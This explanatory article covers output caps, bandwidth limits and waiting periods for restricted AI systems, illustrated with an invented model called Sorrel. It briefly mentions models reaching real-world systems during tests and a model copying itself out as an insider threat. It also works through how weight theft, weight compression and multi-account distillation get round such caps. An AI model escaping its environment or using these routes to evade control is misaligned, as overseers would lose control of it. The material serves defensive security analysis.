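# Egress limits and cooling-off periods for AI outputs in high-risk fields

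## What are egress limits and cooling-off periods, and what harms are they meant to prevent?

An egress limit is a cap on what may leave an AI system. A cooling-off period is a fixed wait between when the system produces an output and when someone releases it. Both controls apply to restricted AI systems, meaning those whose use or outputs are limited because the systems can produce dangerous information, such as a way to break into widely used software or the design of a harmful protein.

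Egress limits take two forms. A rate cap limits output per unit of time, such as bytes per second or reports per week. A size cap limits the length of one output or the total that one recipient may receive. A wait can be a cooling-off period, which ends on a date fixed in advance, or a conditional hold, which ends when a stated condition is met, for instance when a patch (a correction to faulty software) exists.

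None of these controls depends on understanding the output, only on measuring its quantity or the time elapsed. That is much of their appeal, because the people and programs that judge dangerous content make mistakes. It is also their main weakness, because a cap restricts a toxin and a harmless food enzyme of the same length equally.

### One output, from model to recipient

The example from here on is Sorrel, an invented system that finds flaws in software and designs proteins. An imaginary laboratory runs it for a few paying customers, and the figures given for it are also invented.

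A security firm asks Sorrel to examine a library that compresses files. Sorrel finds a memory error and writes a report that describes the flaw, proposes a fix and includes a short program that uses the flaw to take over a computer. A separate program, called a filter, reads the report and removes the attack program. If the filter had classified the whole report as too dangerous, the report would have gone no further.

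The report is then checked against the caps. It is 900 words long, under Sorrel's size cap of 1,500. But the laboratory sends at most five reports a week to any one group of maintainers (the programmers, often volunteers, who look after a piece of software), and this is the sixth, so it waits in a queue until Monday. This delay differs from a cooling-off period because its length depends on traffic.

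On Monday the laboratory sends the maintainers their copy immediately, because they will write the patch. It holds the firm's copy for a cooling-off period of 30 days. The laboratory has to set the wait separately for each kind of recipient, because delaying the maintainers' copy as well would leave the flaw open throughout the wait and protect nobody. After 30 days, an officer of the laboratory checks whether the maintainers have published a patch and whether anyone else has described the flaw in public, then decides whether to send the firm its full copy, send a shortened version or withhold it.

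Once the firm has the report, the laboratory's technical controls no longer apply, and only the contract does. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, has used contracts this way in Project Glasswing, which gives partner organisations access to Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities. Quartz (2026) reported that partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme, and that Anthropic later let them share findings with outsiders under responsible disclosure norms.

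A protein design would go through the same steps in Sorrel, but they would suit it less well. The filter could compare the sequence with those of known toxins. The size cap would hardly matter, because a protein of 300 amino acids can be written in 300 letters. A conditional hold would have no obvious condition for release, because biology has no close equivalent of a patch.

### Three harms

Someone may steal Sorrel itself by copying its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the think tank's research on AI and biotechnology, described tests of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Her team found that removing the safeguards was cheap and close to trivial. A developer would have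 no more control over stolen weights than over published ones.

Distillation is another way to copy a model's abilities. It means training a second model on the first one's outputs. *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees little commercial threat in distillation. He worries more that the copy will have the original's dangerous abilities without its restraints.

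Theft and distillation call for different caps. A thief who has broken into the laboratory's servers bypasses Sorrel's release queue, so the relevant cap is on all traffic leaving the network, measured in bytes per second. Anthropic's bandwidth controls are of this kind. A distiller is a customer who collects answers to use as training data, so the relevant cap is on the total that one customer may draw. That cap fails if the customer can open 50 accounts, so it needs some check on identity. A cooling-off period does little in either case, because the thief bypasses it and the distiller still gets the same data a month later.

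A single output may also do harm. Help Net Security's *Anthropic*, a report from May 2026, describes a flaw that Mythos found in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. Mythos also built a working attack that would let a criminal forge the certificates that make a fake bank website look genuine. The library's maintainers had patched the flaw by then, but the technical details were still secret. A rate cap doesn't prevent this kind of harm, because even one such output a week is too many. A size cap helps only if the dangerous part is long. A cooling-off period helps if someone uses it to write a patch and users then install it.

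The interval helps less against biological weapons. Guerra stresses that getting information from a model is one small step for an attacker, who must still obtain materials, build and test the agent, and release it. Those obstacles make any one answer less dangerous, but they do not give Sorrel's laboratory a task it can finish in 30 days, as maintainers can with a patch.

Finally, outputs may arrive faster than people can check them, which can cause harm even when none of the content is dangerous. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026), a message to an open-source security mailing list, quotes list member Jeremy Stanley on the "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers who use language models to hunt for flaws. According to Anthropic's public dashboard, the company's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software by 2 November 2026. Outside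 security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about 17%, and judged 94.2% of those to be real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, some without any outside review, and had patched 629 of the flaws. Patches take time, so the last figure will lag, but Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the condition for real checking into a line of algebra:

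V × L ≤ C

Here V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the reviewer time each one takes, and C the reviewer time available. Suppose the maintainers of the compression library have 20 hours a week and each Sorrel report takes four hours to review, so five reports fill the week. If Sorrel sends 50, reviewing them would take 200 hours, and the maintainers must either leave nine in ten unread or skim them all. A rate cap limits V directly, and a size cap may reduce L. A cooling-off period changes neither, because the same reports arrive together a month later.

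### What these controls are not

People often mention caps and waits together with four other safeguards that work differently.

When a model refuses, it produces no answer, so there is nothing to count or delay. A content filter blocks or edits a finished output based on its meaning. Caps and waits don't depend on judging the content, and Naito gives a reason to want such controls. If an AI system judges the content, its errors affect the result, and if people judge it, they use up the reviewing time the control was meant to save. Naito is writing about patents, court filings and peer review, where the worry is error more than misuse. The argument applies only partly to Sorrel, because its laboratory would still want a filter for attack programs.

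Limits on who may use a model are a third kind of safeguard. In September 2026, Google kept its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Tiered access is a finer-grained version that gives more sensitive material only to recipients who have passed stricter checks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares such checks to the know-your-customer rules that require American banks to form a reasonable belief about each customer's identity. Egress limits and cooling-off periods instead control how much an admitted user may take out, and how soon.

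Delays in launching a model are the easiest to confuse with a cooling-off period. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay to that release. The Reuters account in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, describes a six-week delay to the start of training for the next model. On either reading, the delay applies to a whole model, and users get its answers immediately once it is released.

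The same essay announced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses any new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. The wait resembles a cooling-off period because it has a fixed length and a defined start, but it delays one use of a model and doesn't hold back any outputs.

### How the governance literature has listed them

Caps on AI output appeared in the policy literature by 2023, as one tool among many for emergencies. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, asked what a developer should do when a model already in public use turns out to be dangerous. They sorted the options into restrictions on users, access frequency limits, restrictions on capabilities or features, restrictions on uses, and shutdown. Under access frequency limits they put hard caps on four quantities:

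- the function calls (instructions to other software) that a model issues in a given time
- the prompts that people submit to it in a given time
- its end users
- the applications that other companies build on it

Only the caps on calls and prompts are rate caps, and a cap on prompts limits output indirectly, by limiting requests.

The paper also recommends output filters against dangerous biological and chemical designs, and frequency limits against harms that grow with volume, such as misinformation. In one of its imagined cases, a company raises the number of prompts it allows per hour. Autonomous agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour can now run without a break, and journalists discover that some of them are helping to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved, safety-critical customers, then lifts it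 after several months. The company in this case uses the cap to respond to an incident, whereas Sorrel's caps apply from the first day.

None of the options in the paper's table delays an individual output. The closest is a moratorium, which keeps an entire model out of service until independent reviewers approve its return. O'Brien and his co-authors say they were writing only about models that users reach through an interface the developer controls, and they considered the restrictions largely unenforceable for open models. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the list of corrections a year later, including limits on access frequency.

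For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 safety measures, which included neither a cap on output nor a wait before release. One measure would have developers check identities before giving access to models with very high potential for misuse, or to "users producing large amounts of output". Heavy use would therefore trigger an identity check, but the measure would not limit how much the user could produce afterwards.

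Only 9% of the experts called identity checks infeasible, though that was the highest share for any measure. Uuk and colleagues had told the experts to rate each measure as if the law demanded it, developers carried it out properly and a capable regulator supervised them. Identity checks scored fairly low on effectiveness. People from industry, who might know most about the practical obstacles, made up only 7.9% of the sample.

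Both documents are now historical, and by 2026 the big platforms offered many of these controls as standard. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what model vendors provide, found account identification and request logs at all four vendors it examined. At OpenAI, it found rate-limit controls in the same administrative tools as spending alerts and API keys. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists rate limits, identity controls, monitoring and staged access to capabilities as measures for companies that host models. *SAGE* (2026), a design proposal, includes lower limits in a series of escalating responses that extends to pausing a release or rolling it back. However, these measures limit use of the service, and a customer who stays within the limits still gets each answer immediately.

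### Does any regime combine caps and waits?

None of the company policies or research proposals described here combines a cap on AI outputs with a waiting period across high-risk fields, though statutes or official codes might.

Naito's proposal includes both a limit and a waiting period, but applies them at the institution that receives the material rather than at its source. For example, a patent office would cap its examiners' reviewing time at 100 hours a week. Anyone who wanted to submit more than a set allowance would have to be verified as a person and, for each extra submission, spend some of their own time waiting. The scheme is theoretical, and Naito describes its central constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis.

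The closest example in use is Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. The company commits to pacing its reports to what maintainers can absorb, and to agreeing on a rate with a project before sending it large numbers of findings. This works as a rate cap, although the policy gives no figure. To give software makers time to fix flaws, the company also aims to withhold the details from the public for 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or until a patch appears if that is sooner. These disclosure windows apply to flaws reported from 1 January 2027; a 90-day deadline covers those reported earlier.

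As in the Sorrel example, each control in this policy protects a different group. The cap protects maintainers from overload, and the wait protects software users from attackers. But the policy is voluntary, binds only Anthropic, and lets the company depart from its own timelines. Its pacing does not apply to flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The policy also covers only software flaws, so it would not cover a protein design.

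## Can a cap on outgoing data stop a model from being copied?

A cap on outgoing data can make copying a model over a network so slow that the developer has time to notice and cut the connection, but it cannot rule out theft. The cap works because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. The weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, fill roughly a terabyte (a trillion bytes) or more. Roy Rinberg, in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, puts Claude Opus's typical answer to a competition mathematics problem at about 18,000 bits, or 2,250 bytes. About 440 million such answers would fill a terabyte.

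### How long copying takes

The shortest possible copying time is the size of the weights divided by the permitted rate:

T = S / R

Here T is the time, S is the size of the weights, and R is the rate at which data may leave. Suppose Sorrel's weights fill 1 TB.

| Permitted rate | Data allowed out per day | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MB/s | 864 GB | about 28 hours |
| 1 MB/s | 86 GB | about 12 days |
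| 100 KB/s | 8.6 GB | about 116 days |

These times assume that the thief gets the whole allowance around the clock. They also assume that the thief needs the whole file, which may be wrong. Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, estimated that attackers could compress weights up to 16-fold with little loss of quality. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) examined the same risk in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. At 16-fold compression, the 116 days become about a week, and the 28 hours become less than two.

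The cap has to be low enough that copying takes longer than the laboratory's response. If Sorrel's staff need three days to notice a theft, confirm it and cut the connection, the cap must be below about 3.9 MB/s. If the thief can shrink the weights 16-fold, the cap must be below about 240 KB/s. Rinberg expects a cap to turn a theft that finishes before anyone can react into one that takes days or weeks. Monitoring and response then have to extend the theft to about two years, by which time newer models would have overtaken the stolen one.

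*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024) proposes capping only the suspicious part of outgoing traffic, which allows a very low cap. A language model measures how surprising the data looks. Ordinary prose passes freely, and only the rest counts against the cap. If that cap were 1 GB a day, sending out GPT-4's weights, which the paper assumes are 2 TB, would take 2,000 days. Unlike a plain cap, though, the scheme depends on judging content, and its author expects images and audio to be harder to handle than text.

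### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic announced a cap on the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its model weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers more than 100 new security controls, and the company considered the cap unusual and experimental among them.

Anthropic called the controls preliminary. It expected rate limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker deep inside its systems, which implies that the limits were not yet that low in May 2025. To limit outgoing data, staff first had to find out where it was going, and this had already helped them detect and respond to intrusions. The company also saw the controls as preparation for an air gap, which would keep the weights on a network with no outside connection.

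In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed the bandwidth controls first among its notable security measures. It claimed that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, not that they prevent it. The company gives no rate in either description, so outsiders cannot calculate how long copying would take. In both documents, it also says its protections are not meant to withstand nation-state attackers or sophisticated insiders.

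Anthropic's later plans concentrate on isolation. In a May 2026 entry in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had prototyped air-gapped working, mainly to learn how much this would reduce productivity, and it planned to move inference systems (those that generate answers) into isolated environments soon. The public roadmap does not mention bandwidth caps, but Anthropic redacts that version, so the full one may mention them.

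The same update describes a prototype that checks whether outgoing text came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic says the purpose is to protect the integrity of its models' output. Rinberg also connects this kind of check to theft, since a cap limits how much data may leave and the check makes it harder to pass off other data as the model's answers.

### The SL5 guidance

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for the limit to be built into hardware. It is a preliminary draft (version 0.1) by members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that includes people from AI companies. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, RAND's term for protection that could plausibly withstand the most capable state attackers. Current best practice at AI companies does not reach this level, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level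 5 Taskforce*.

The draft adds guidance to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's control SC-7(10) requires an organisation to prevent the removal of information and to test whether it has succeeded. Thiergart and colleagues apply this general control to model weights. They would keep the weights in isolated networks, each inside a single facility, and physically limit how fast data can leave. This limit would hold even if every other defence had failed and nobody had noticed the attack.

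The guidance assumes that the protected models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". If they are not, the organisation needs other controls. The draft leaves each organisation to choose its own cap based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

An organisation can make the assumption more likely to hold by sending out less data. It can keep data-intensive systems inside the boundary, combine results before release, or remove the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Anything too large for the cap must be moved on encrypted physical media. This could be expensive for a company that trains one model across several distant sites, because the sites must exchange large amounts of data. The authors concede that such training may be infeasible under their limit.

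Proposals to cap outgoing data mainly concern a laboratory that uses its best model for its own research, on a network with no outside connections. A public chatbot is a much harder case because it has to send text to all its users.

### How much text does a large AI company send out?

Rinberg estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB. A cap just high enough to serve OpenAI's customers would then let a thief copy the model in about a day. Since 1 TB a day is 11.6 MB/s, even the loosest of the three caps in the table above would be too tight for the service.

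The estimate is rough and contains an arithmetic error. Rinberg starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day in November 2025. He counts two bytes per token and gets about 500 GB, takes half of that as output, and guesses that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter. But a trillion tokens at two bytes each is 2 TB, so his method should give 4 TB a day and a copying time of six hours.

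His assumption about the share of tokens that are output probably errs in the opposite direction. He suspects the share is less than half, and a commenter on his post, also using OpenRouter's numbers, suggests 10%. Using 10% brings the total back to about 0.8 TB a day, close to his original figure.

The same commenter separately estimated that a single data centre produces 1 to 10 TB of output a day and that a model's weights take up 1 to 10 TB, based on Google's published token counts and Elon Musk's statements about the size of xAI's models. Rinberg largely agreed. Within those ranges, copying the weights would take between 2.4 hours and ten days. The SL5 assumption therefore does not hold for a busy public service unless the company reduces its traffic.

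A cap works far better for a restricted AI system with few customers. If Sorrel sent 1,000 reports a day at 10 KB each, its outgoing traffic would total 10 MB a day. If the laboratory set the cap at ten times that amount, copying 1 TB would still take 27 years.

The advantage also depends on the weights being large. Companies often adapt a model with a LoRA, a small set of extra weights trained for one purpose, which Rinberg says can easily be as small as 10 to 200 MB. A 100 MB LoRA can be copied out in about 17 minutes under a 100 KB/s cap. The research notes and code behind a model can be smaller still, so a cap chosen to protect the weights does little to protect the notes and code.

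### Reducing the traffic by compression

If the company compresses its text before sending it, it can provide the same service with less bandwidth, so the cap can be lower. Rinberg takes this idea from an earlier post by Ryan Greenblatt on upload limits and tests how much compression can lower the cap.

His basic method uses a language model's predictions. Before each token, the model gives every candidate a probability p, and sending the token that comes next takes about −log₂ p bits. A token with a 90% chance takes about 0.15 bits, and one with a chance of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10. A computer outside the boundary runs the same model, makes the same predictions and recovers the text exactly. Because the prediction model has to sit outside the protected area, it should be one that the company can accept losing.

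On two large collections of real chatbot conversations, a small general model reduced the text to 18% of its original size, and versions tuned to particular topics reduced it to 9%. Rinberg calculates that these reductions would increase the time needed to copy a model from one day to about five and ten days, respectively.

He reduced the data further by asking the model to rewrite its own answers as briefly as possible. After compression, the rewritten answers to mathematics and coding problems were about 3% of their original size. He estimates that copying the model would then take about 20 days, but the customer would no longer receive the original wording.

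In Rinberg's most extreme scheme, a small model attempts a problem, sends the large model ten yes-or-no questions and uses the replies to revise its answer, so only ten bits have to leave the protected area. The small model then solved 23–72% of the problems it had first got wrong on easier tests, and 7–38% on harder ones. If the scheme worked every time, copying the large model would take 250 days, but Rinberg says it is not ready for production. On the easier tests, the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain there came from rechecking its work.

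The thief can offset these savings by compressing the weights. If the company shrinks its text 11-fold and the thief shrinks the weights 16-fold, copying takes about 17 hours instead of a day. This comparison slightly favors the thief, because 16-fold is the top of the estimate for weights and involves some loss of quality, while the 11-fold figure for text involves none. Still, a company that relies on exact compression of its text cannot assume that the savings will outweigh the thief's.

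Rinberg also warns that none of this stops a customer from asking a dangerous question. How dangerous a single answer is depends little on the model's size, so caps on answers need separate treatment.

### Bursts and outages

Customer traffic varies through the day. Suppose Sorrel's traffic averages just under 100 KB/s but reaches 300 KB/s in the busiest hours. A fixed cap then has to allow 300 KB/s at all times, which cuts the minimum copying time from 116 days to 39.

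A rule known as a token bucket avoids most of that loss. (These tokens are units of allowance, unrelated to the pieces of text above.) The allowance builds up at a steady rate r until it reaches a maximum B, and every byte sent uses some of it up. In a period of length t, the most that can leave is

B + r × t

With r at 100 KB/s and B at 10 GB, the system can run at its peak rate for nearly 14 hours, yet copying 1 TB still takes about 115 days. The laboratory has to keep B small compared with the weights, because if B were 1 TB, a full bucket would let the entire model out at once.

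The risk of causing a noticeable outage limits how fast a thief can copy a model. A commenter questioned whether anyone could use all of OpenAI's outgoing capacity for a day, since every customer's request would fail and someone would surely notice, and Rinberg agreed that they would. If a thief could take only 10% of the traffic without causing alarm, copying would take ten times as long.

That argument holds only if the cap is close to normal traffic. Under a looser cap, someone copying the model could use the spare capacity without disrupting anyone. The company would then have to rely on monitoring total volume, the kind of detection Anthropic described in 2025.

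### Copying through answers

A cap designed to protect a model's weights does almost nothing to prevent distillation. Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because others could use them to distil or reverse engineer the model.

Suppose Sorrel's laboratory opened the system to the public, and a rival wanted 10 million answers as training data. At 2,250 bytes each, the answers would total 22.5 GB, about 2% of the size of a 1 TB model. A cap of 1 MB/s would let them all through in a little over six hours. They would also pass a check that outgoing text came from the right model, because they would be real answers to paying customers. A tighter cap on total output would cut off honest customers long before it stopped the rival.

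That leaves the cap on each customer's total, which in practice means a cap on each account. If X is the number of answers the rival wants, N the number of accounts it controls and q the daily limit per account, the collection takes

t = X / (N × q)

days. With a limit of 200 answers a day, one account would need 50,000 days, or about 137 years. With 1,000 accounts the rival would need 50 days, and with 20,000 it would need two and a half. Halving the limit would double these times, but the rival could restore them by opening twice as many accounts, while an honest heavy user would simply lose half the service.

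So the protection depends mostly on how hard it is to open another account. The cap hardly matters if an account requires only an email address, but opening 20,000 accounts becomes expensive if each requires a verified identity and a separate means of payment. An identity check that starts only when an account produces large amounts of output, like the measure that Uuk and colleagues put to their experts, has the same weakness, because each of the 20,000 accounts may produce too little to trigger it.

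The cap would work better if the laboratory applied it to the person or company behind the accounts, but the laboratory would then have to work out which accounts belong together. Anthropic plans to have an automated system by January 2027 that investigates patterns across many users and interactions. The system will at first cover some of the company's products and look for cyber attacks, but linking accounts would require similar work.

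Even a cap on each actor fails if someone the company did not approve gets access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms obtained an access key and used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. This access remained open for several weeks in 2026, until Anthropic closed it after an outside tip. Nobody took any weights, so a bandwidth cap would have made no difference. A size cap on the key would at least have limited how many answers the contractors could get.

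### Every outgoing channel counts

The rate in the copying-time formula is the combined rate of every route out. If Sorrel's main connection is capped at 100 KB/s but an uncapped backup link can carry 1 GB/s, the minimum time to copy 1 TB falls from 116 days to 17 minutes. If the laboratory keeps the same weights at several sites, it has to add up the caps at all of them. Rinberg points out that a cap is easy to verify, since it needs fewer than 200 lines of code, or just a wire of limited capacity. Establishing that there is no uncapped route beside it is harder.

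The weights of a commercial model are rarely stored in one place. In February 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post criticizing how the company follows its Responsible Scaling Policy, argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. The post's claim that Anthropic is probably breaking its own policy is hard to judge from outside, but its premise about hosts is sound. A cap on Anthropic's own network does not restrict data leaving a partner's network.

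Anthropic requires partners to have security controls equivalent to its own. The examples it gave in 2025, which it did not present as a complete list, include multi-factor authentication, audit logs and penetration testing, but not bandwidth limits. Anthropic also said it still had work to do on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Every exception to a bandwidth cap lets data leave faster.

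Data can also leave on physical media, which a network cap cannot restrict. The SL5 draft requires encryption and physical safeguards for data that leaves this way, as well as controls on who may enter the facility. It also forbids direct network links between the enclaves that hold the weights, which limits the number of connections that need a cap.

A model could also use an open channel. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Claude models reached real-world systems during safety tests in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that might copy itself out as a form of insider threat. They expect the defences against hostile states to cover much of this threat, but their first draft contains no measures specific to it.

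## How small must an answer be to be safe?

No answer is safe just because it is short. Limiting an AI system to a few bits (a bit is a single yes-or-no choice) leaves it almost no room to manipulate its readers, but even one bit can help an attacker who has asked the right question.

Much of the thinking about very short answers concerns oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed ways to control an oracle more intelligent than any human. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can only pick its answer from a list its operators have approved.

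Both papers deal with a system that has its own goals and might use its answers to influence people. Sorrel's laboratory must also guard against customers misusing true answers. Short answers protect much better against manipulation than against misuse.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking which company's shares will do best over the next week. With 1,000 companies to choose from, the procedure would be:

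1. The operators write a list, L, of the answers they will accept, here the names of the companies. They leave out anything that might be dangerous.
2. They choose a rule for scoring the answer. The oracle's only goal is a high score.
3. The oracle picks one name and cannot add an explanation.
4. The operators act on the answer and wait a week to see how the shares perform.
5. They score the answer and end the session.

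The suggested scoring rule is

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of answers on the list and r is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. The best performer earns 1, the worst earns 0, and the company in 100th place earns about 0.9.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, as a worst case, that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible message would lead its operators to release it. The oracle cannot send that message unless the operators have put it on the list. The protection therefore depends on the operators' judgement of what is safe to list, not on how clever the oracle is.

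Each score must also depend on only one answer, because an oracle that tried to maximise its total score over many sessions might give individually harmless answers that are dangerous together.

Operators who want more general answers could instead estimate K, the length of the shortest harmful message, and allow only answers shorter than K. The paper gives no method for measuring K, and its five-bit limit is only an illustration.

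Even a short answer can change the thing it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 made-up companies in a simulation where published forecasts partly fulfil themselves. A company on course for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if the public saw a forecast of 6. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle with a lot of freedom over its wording may phrase a prediction so that it comes true. A fixed list of answers removes that freedom, but naming a company can still move its share price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it.

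Scoring can be expensive too. If the oracle recommends one research project from a list, its operators won't know how the others would have turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the recommended project alongside one picked at random, then scoring the oracle on the difference between their results. To get an answer of about ten bits, the operators would have to pay for a second project and wait for both to finish.

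Useful questions that fit these rules seem hard to find. In a post called *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to oracles, including $350 for the best question for the low-bandwidth design. Armstrong later reminded entrants that every question needed an automated way to check the answer, because some had misunderstood how the designs worked.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* calls oracles "not particularly safe", though safer than general AI systems. One risk it describes is that people may come to depend on oracles. Restricting answers to a short list doesn't help with that, since operators who follow every ten-bit recommendation have in practice handed over the decision.

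### Why the limit has to count every answer

A sender can use n bits to select one of 2ⁿ messages. An answer chosen from a list of 1,000 carries just under 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A hundred such answers carry about 1,000 bits.

A size cap on each answer limits very little if the number of questions is unlimited. Each base in a gene is one of four, so specifying it takes two bits, and a gene 1,500 bases long takes 3,000 bits. A series of 300 ten-bit answers could spell it out.

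| Item | Bits | Ten-bit answers needed to carry it |
|---|---|---|
| One choice from 1,000 answers | about 10 | 1 |
| 100 such choices | about 1,000 | 100 |
| A gene of 1,500 bases | 3,000 | 300 |
| A typical mathematics answer from Claude Opus | 18,000 | 1,800 |
| Sorrel's 900-word report, uncompressed | about 43,000 | 4,300 |
| 1 TB of model weights | 8 trillion | 800 billion |

Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which operators trust messages of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. The operators could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. They can check the 32 possible messages for each half, but nobody has checked the 1,024 messages that the two halves can form together.

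The proposed remedy is to verify the first half of an answer before asking for the second. This works only if the first half can be checked on its own. If Sorrel names the folder that contains a flaw, for instance, the maintainers may have to find the flaw themselves to confirm that the folder is right.

The same difficulty applies to systems that answer in ordinary prose. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proves that a cap on harmful information has to account for the information that builds up across questions, and that such a cap always makes the system less useful to honest users.

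### A cap for weights cannot protect a gene

A terabyte of weights holds as many bits as 2.7 billion genes of 1,500 bases each. A limit of 100 KB/s would delay the copying of Sorrel's weights by months, but one such gene would take only about four milliseconds to send.

For the gene to take a year to send, the laboratory would have to cap output at about one bit every three hours. At that rate, a typical mathematics answer would take six years, and Sorrel's 900-word report more than 14. No single rate cap can protect both the weights and the gene while leaving a usable service. A size cap does no better, because a useful gene and a dangerous one can be the same length.

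### Length is a poor guide to danger

The number of bits in an answer shows how many alternatives it can rule out, but not what someone can do with it. Suppose the compression library consists of 1,024 files and Sorrel names the one with the memory error. A maintainer can use that ten-bit answer to start on a patch, but an attacker can also use it to decide where to look. An attacker who already has a half-finished attack program and asks whether it would work needs only one bit. A long report on a flaw that every user has patched may do no harm.

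The length of a message also depends on what the recipient already has. If a 3,000-bit gene is in a public database of a billion sequences, its entry number takes only about 30 bits, and the recipient can look up the rest. A laboratory that set its cap just below 3,000 bits to block that gene would have set it about a hundred times too high.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "counterfactual" oracle, allows answers of any length. Usually people read the answer, and the oracle gets no score for it. Occasionally, an automated system hides the answer from everyone and scores it against what later happens. Because only unread answers are scored, the oracle has no incentive to manipulate its readers, provided that nobody can tamper with the scoring. The design does nothing to prevent misuse, because a true but dangerous answer would still earn full marks.

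### Fixed menus

Defenders of very short answers can reply that safety depends on who chose the possible answers. With a fixed menu, people can read every entry before the system picks one, so the system cannot insert its own text.

Each extra bit doubles the number of menu entries to check, which limits how long the menu can be. At one minute per entry, checking 32 entries (5 bits) takes about half an hour, and checking 1,000 (about 10 bits) takes about 17 hours. Checking a million (about 20 bits) would take more than eight years of full-time work. Ten bits is therefore close to the practical limit for a menu that people check by hand.

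A menu of possible answers works well for ranking and sorting. Sorrel could pick which of 1,000 existing enzyme designs a customer should test next, which might save the customer months of laboratory work. But it could not use a menu to propose a new enzyme, which is what many customers would be paying for.

Reading the entries in the compression library also does little to prevent misuse, because each of the 1,024 file names is safe to read on its own. The harm comes from learning which one answers the question, so the laboratory has to vet the question and the person asking it as well.

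### Answers that a program can check

Another approach is to let the system write at any length but have a program check the result and pass on only the verdict. The forum post *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi* describes this for mathematics. People state a theorem in a formal language, the AI system writes a proof, and the checker reports in one bit whether the proof is correct. The checker then discards the proof, so nobody reads it.

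The post extends the method to NP, a class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Suppose the maintainers have patched the compression library and want to know whether a small file can still crash it. Sorrel writes a file, and an isolated computer opens it. Nobody receives the file, and the maintainers learn only whether the library crashed. A crash proves that the patch failed. If the library doesn't crash, another file might still crash it.

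Showing that no such file exists takes a proof. Analysts often turn a security question into a set of logical conditions and give it to a solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy them all. A solver that finds a solution can display it. One that reports that no solution exists has nothing to display, so Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, accepts that report only with a certificate, a list of steps that a small program can check. A simple example has four conditions:

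- x is true or y is true
- x is true or y is false
- x is false or y is true
- x is false or y is false

If x is false, the first condition requires y to be true, which makes the second fail. So x must be true. The third condition then requires y to be true, which makes the last fail. The checker only has to follow these steps, not search for a solution itself.

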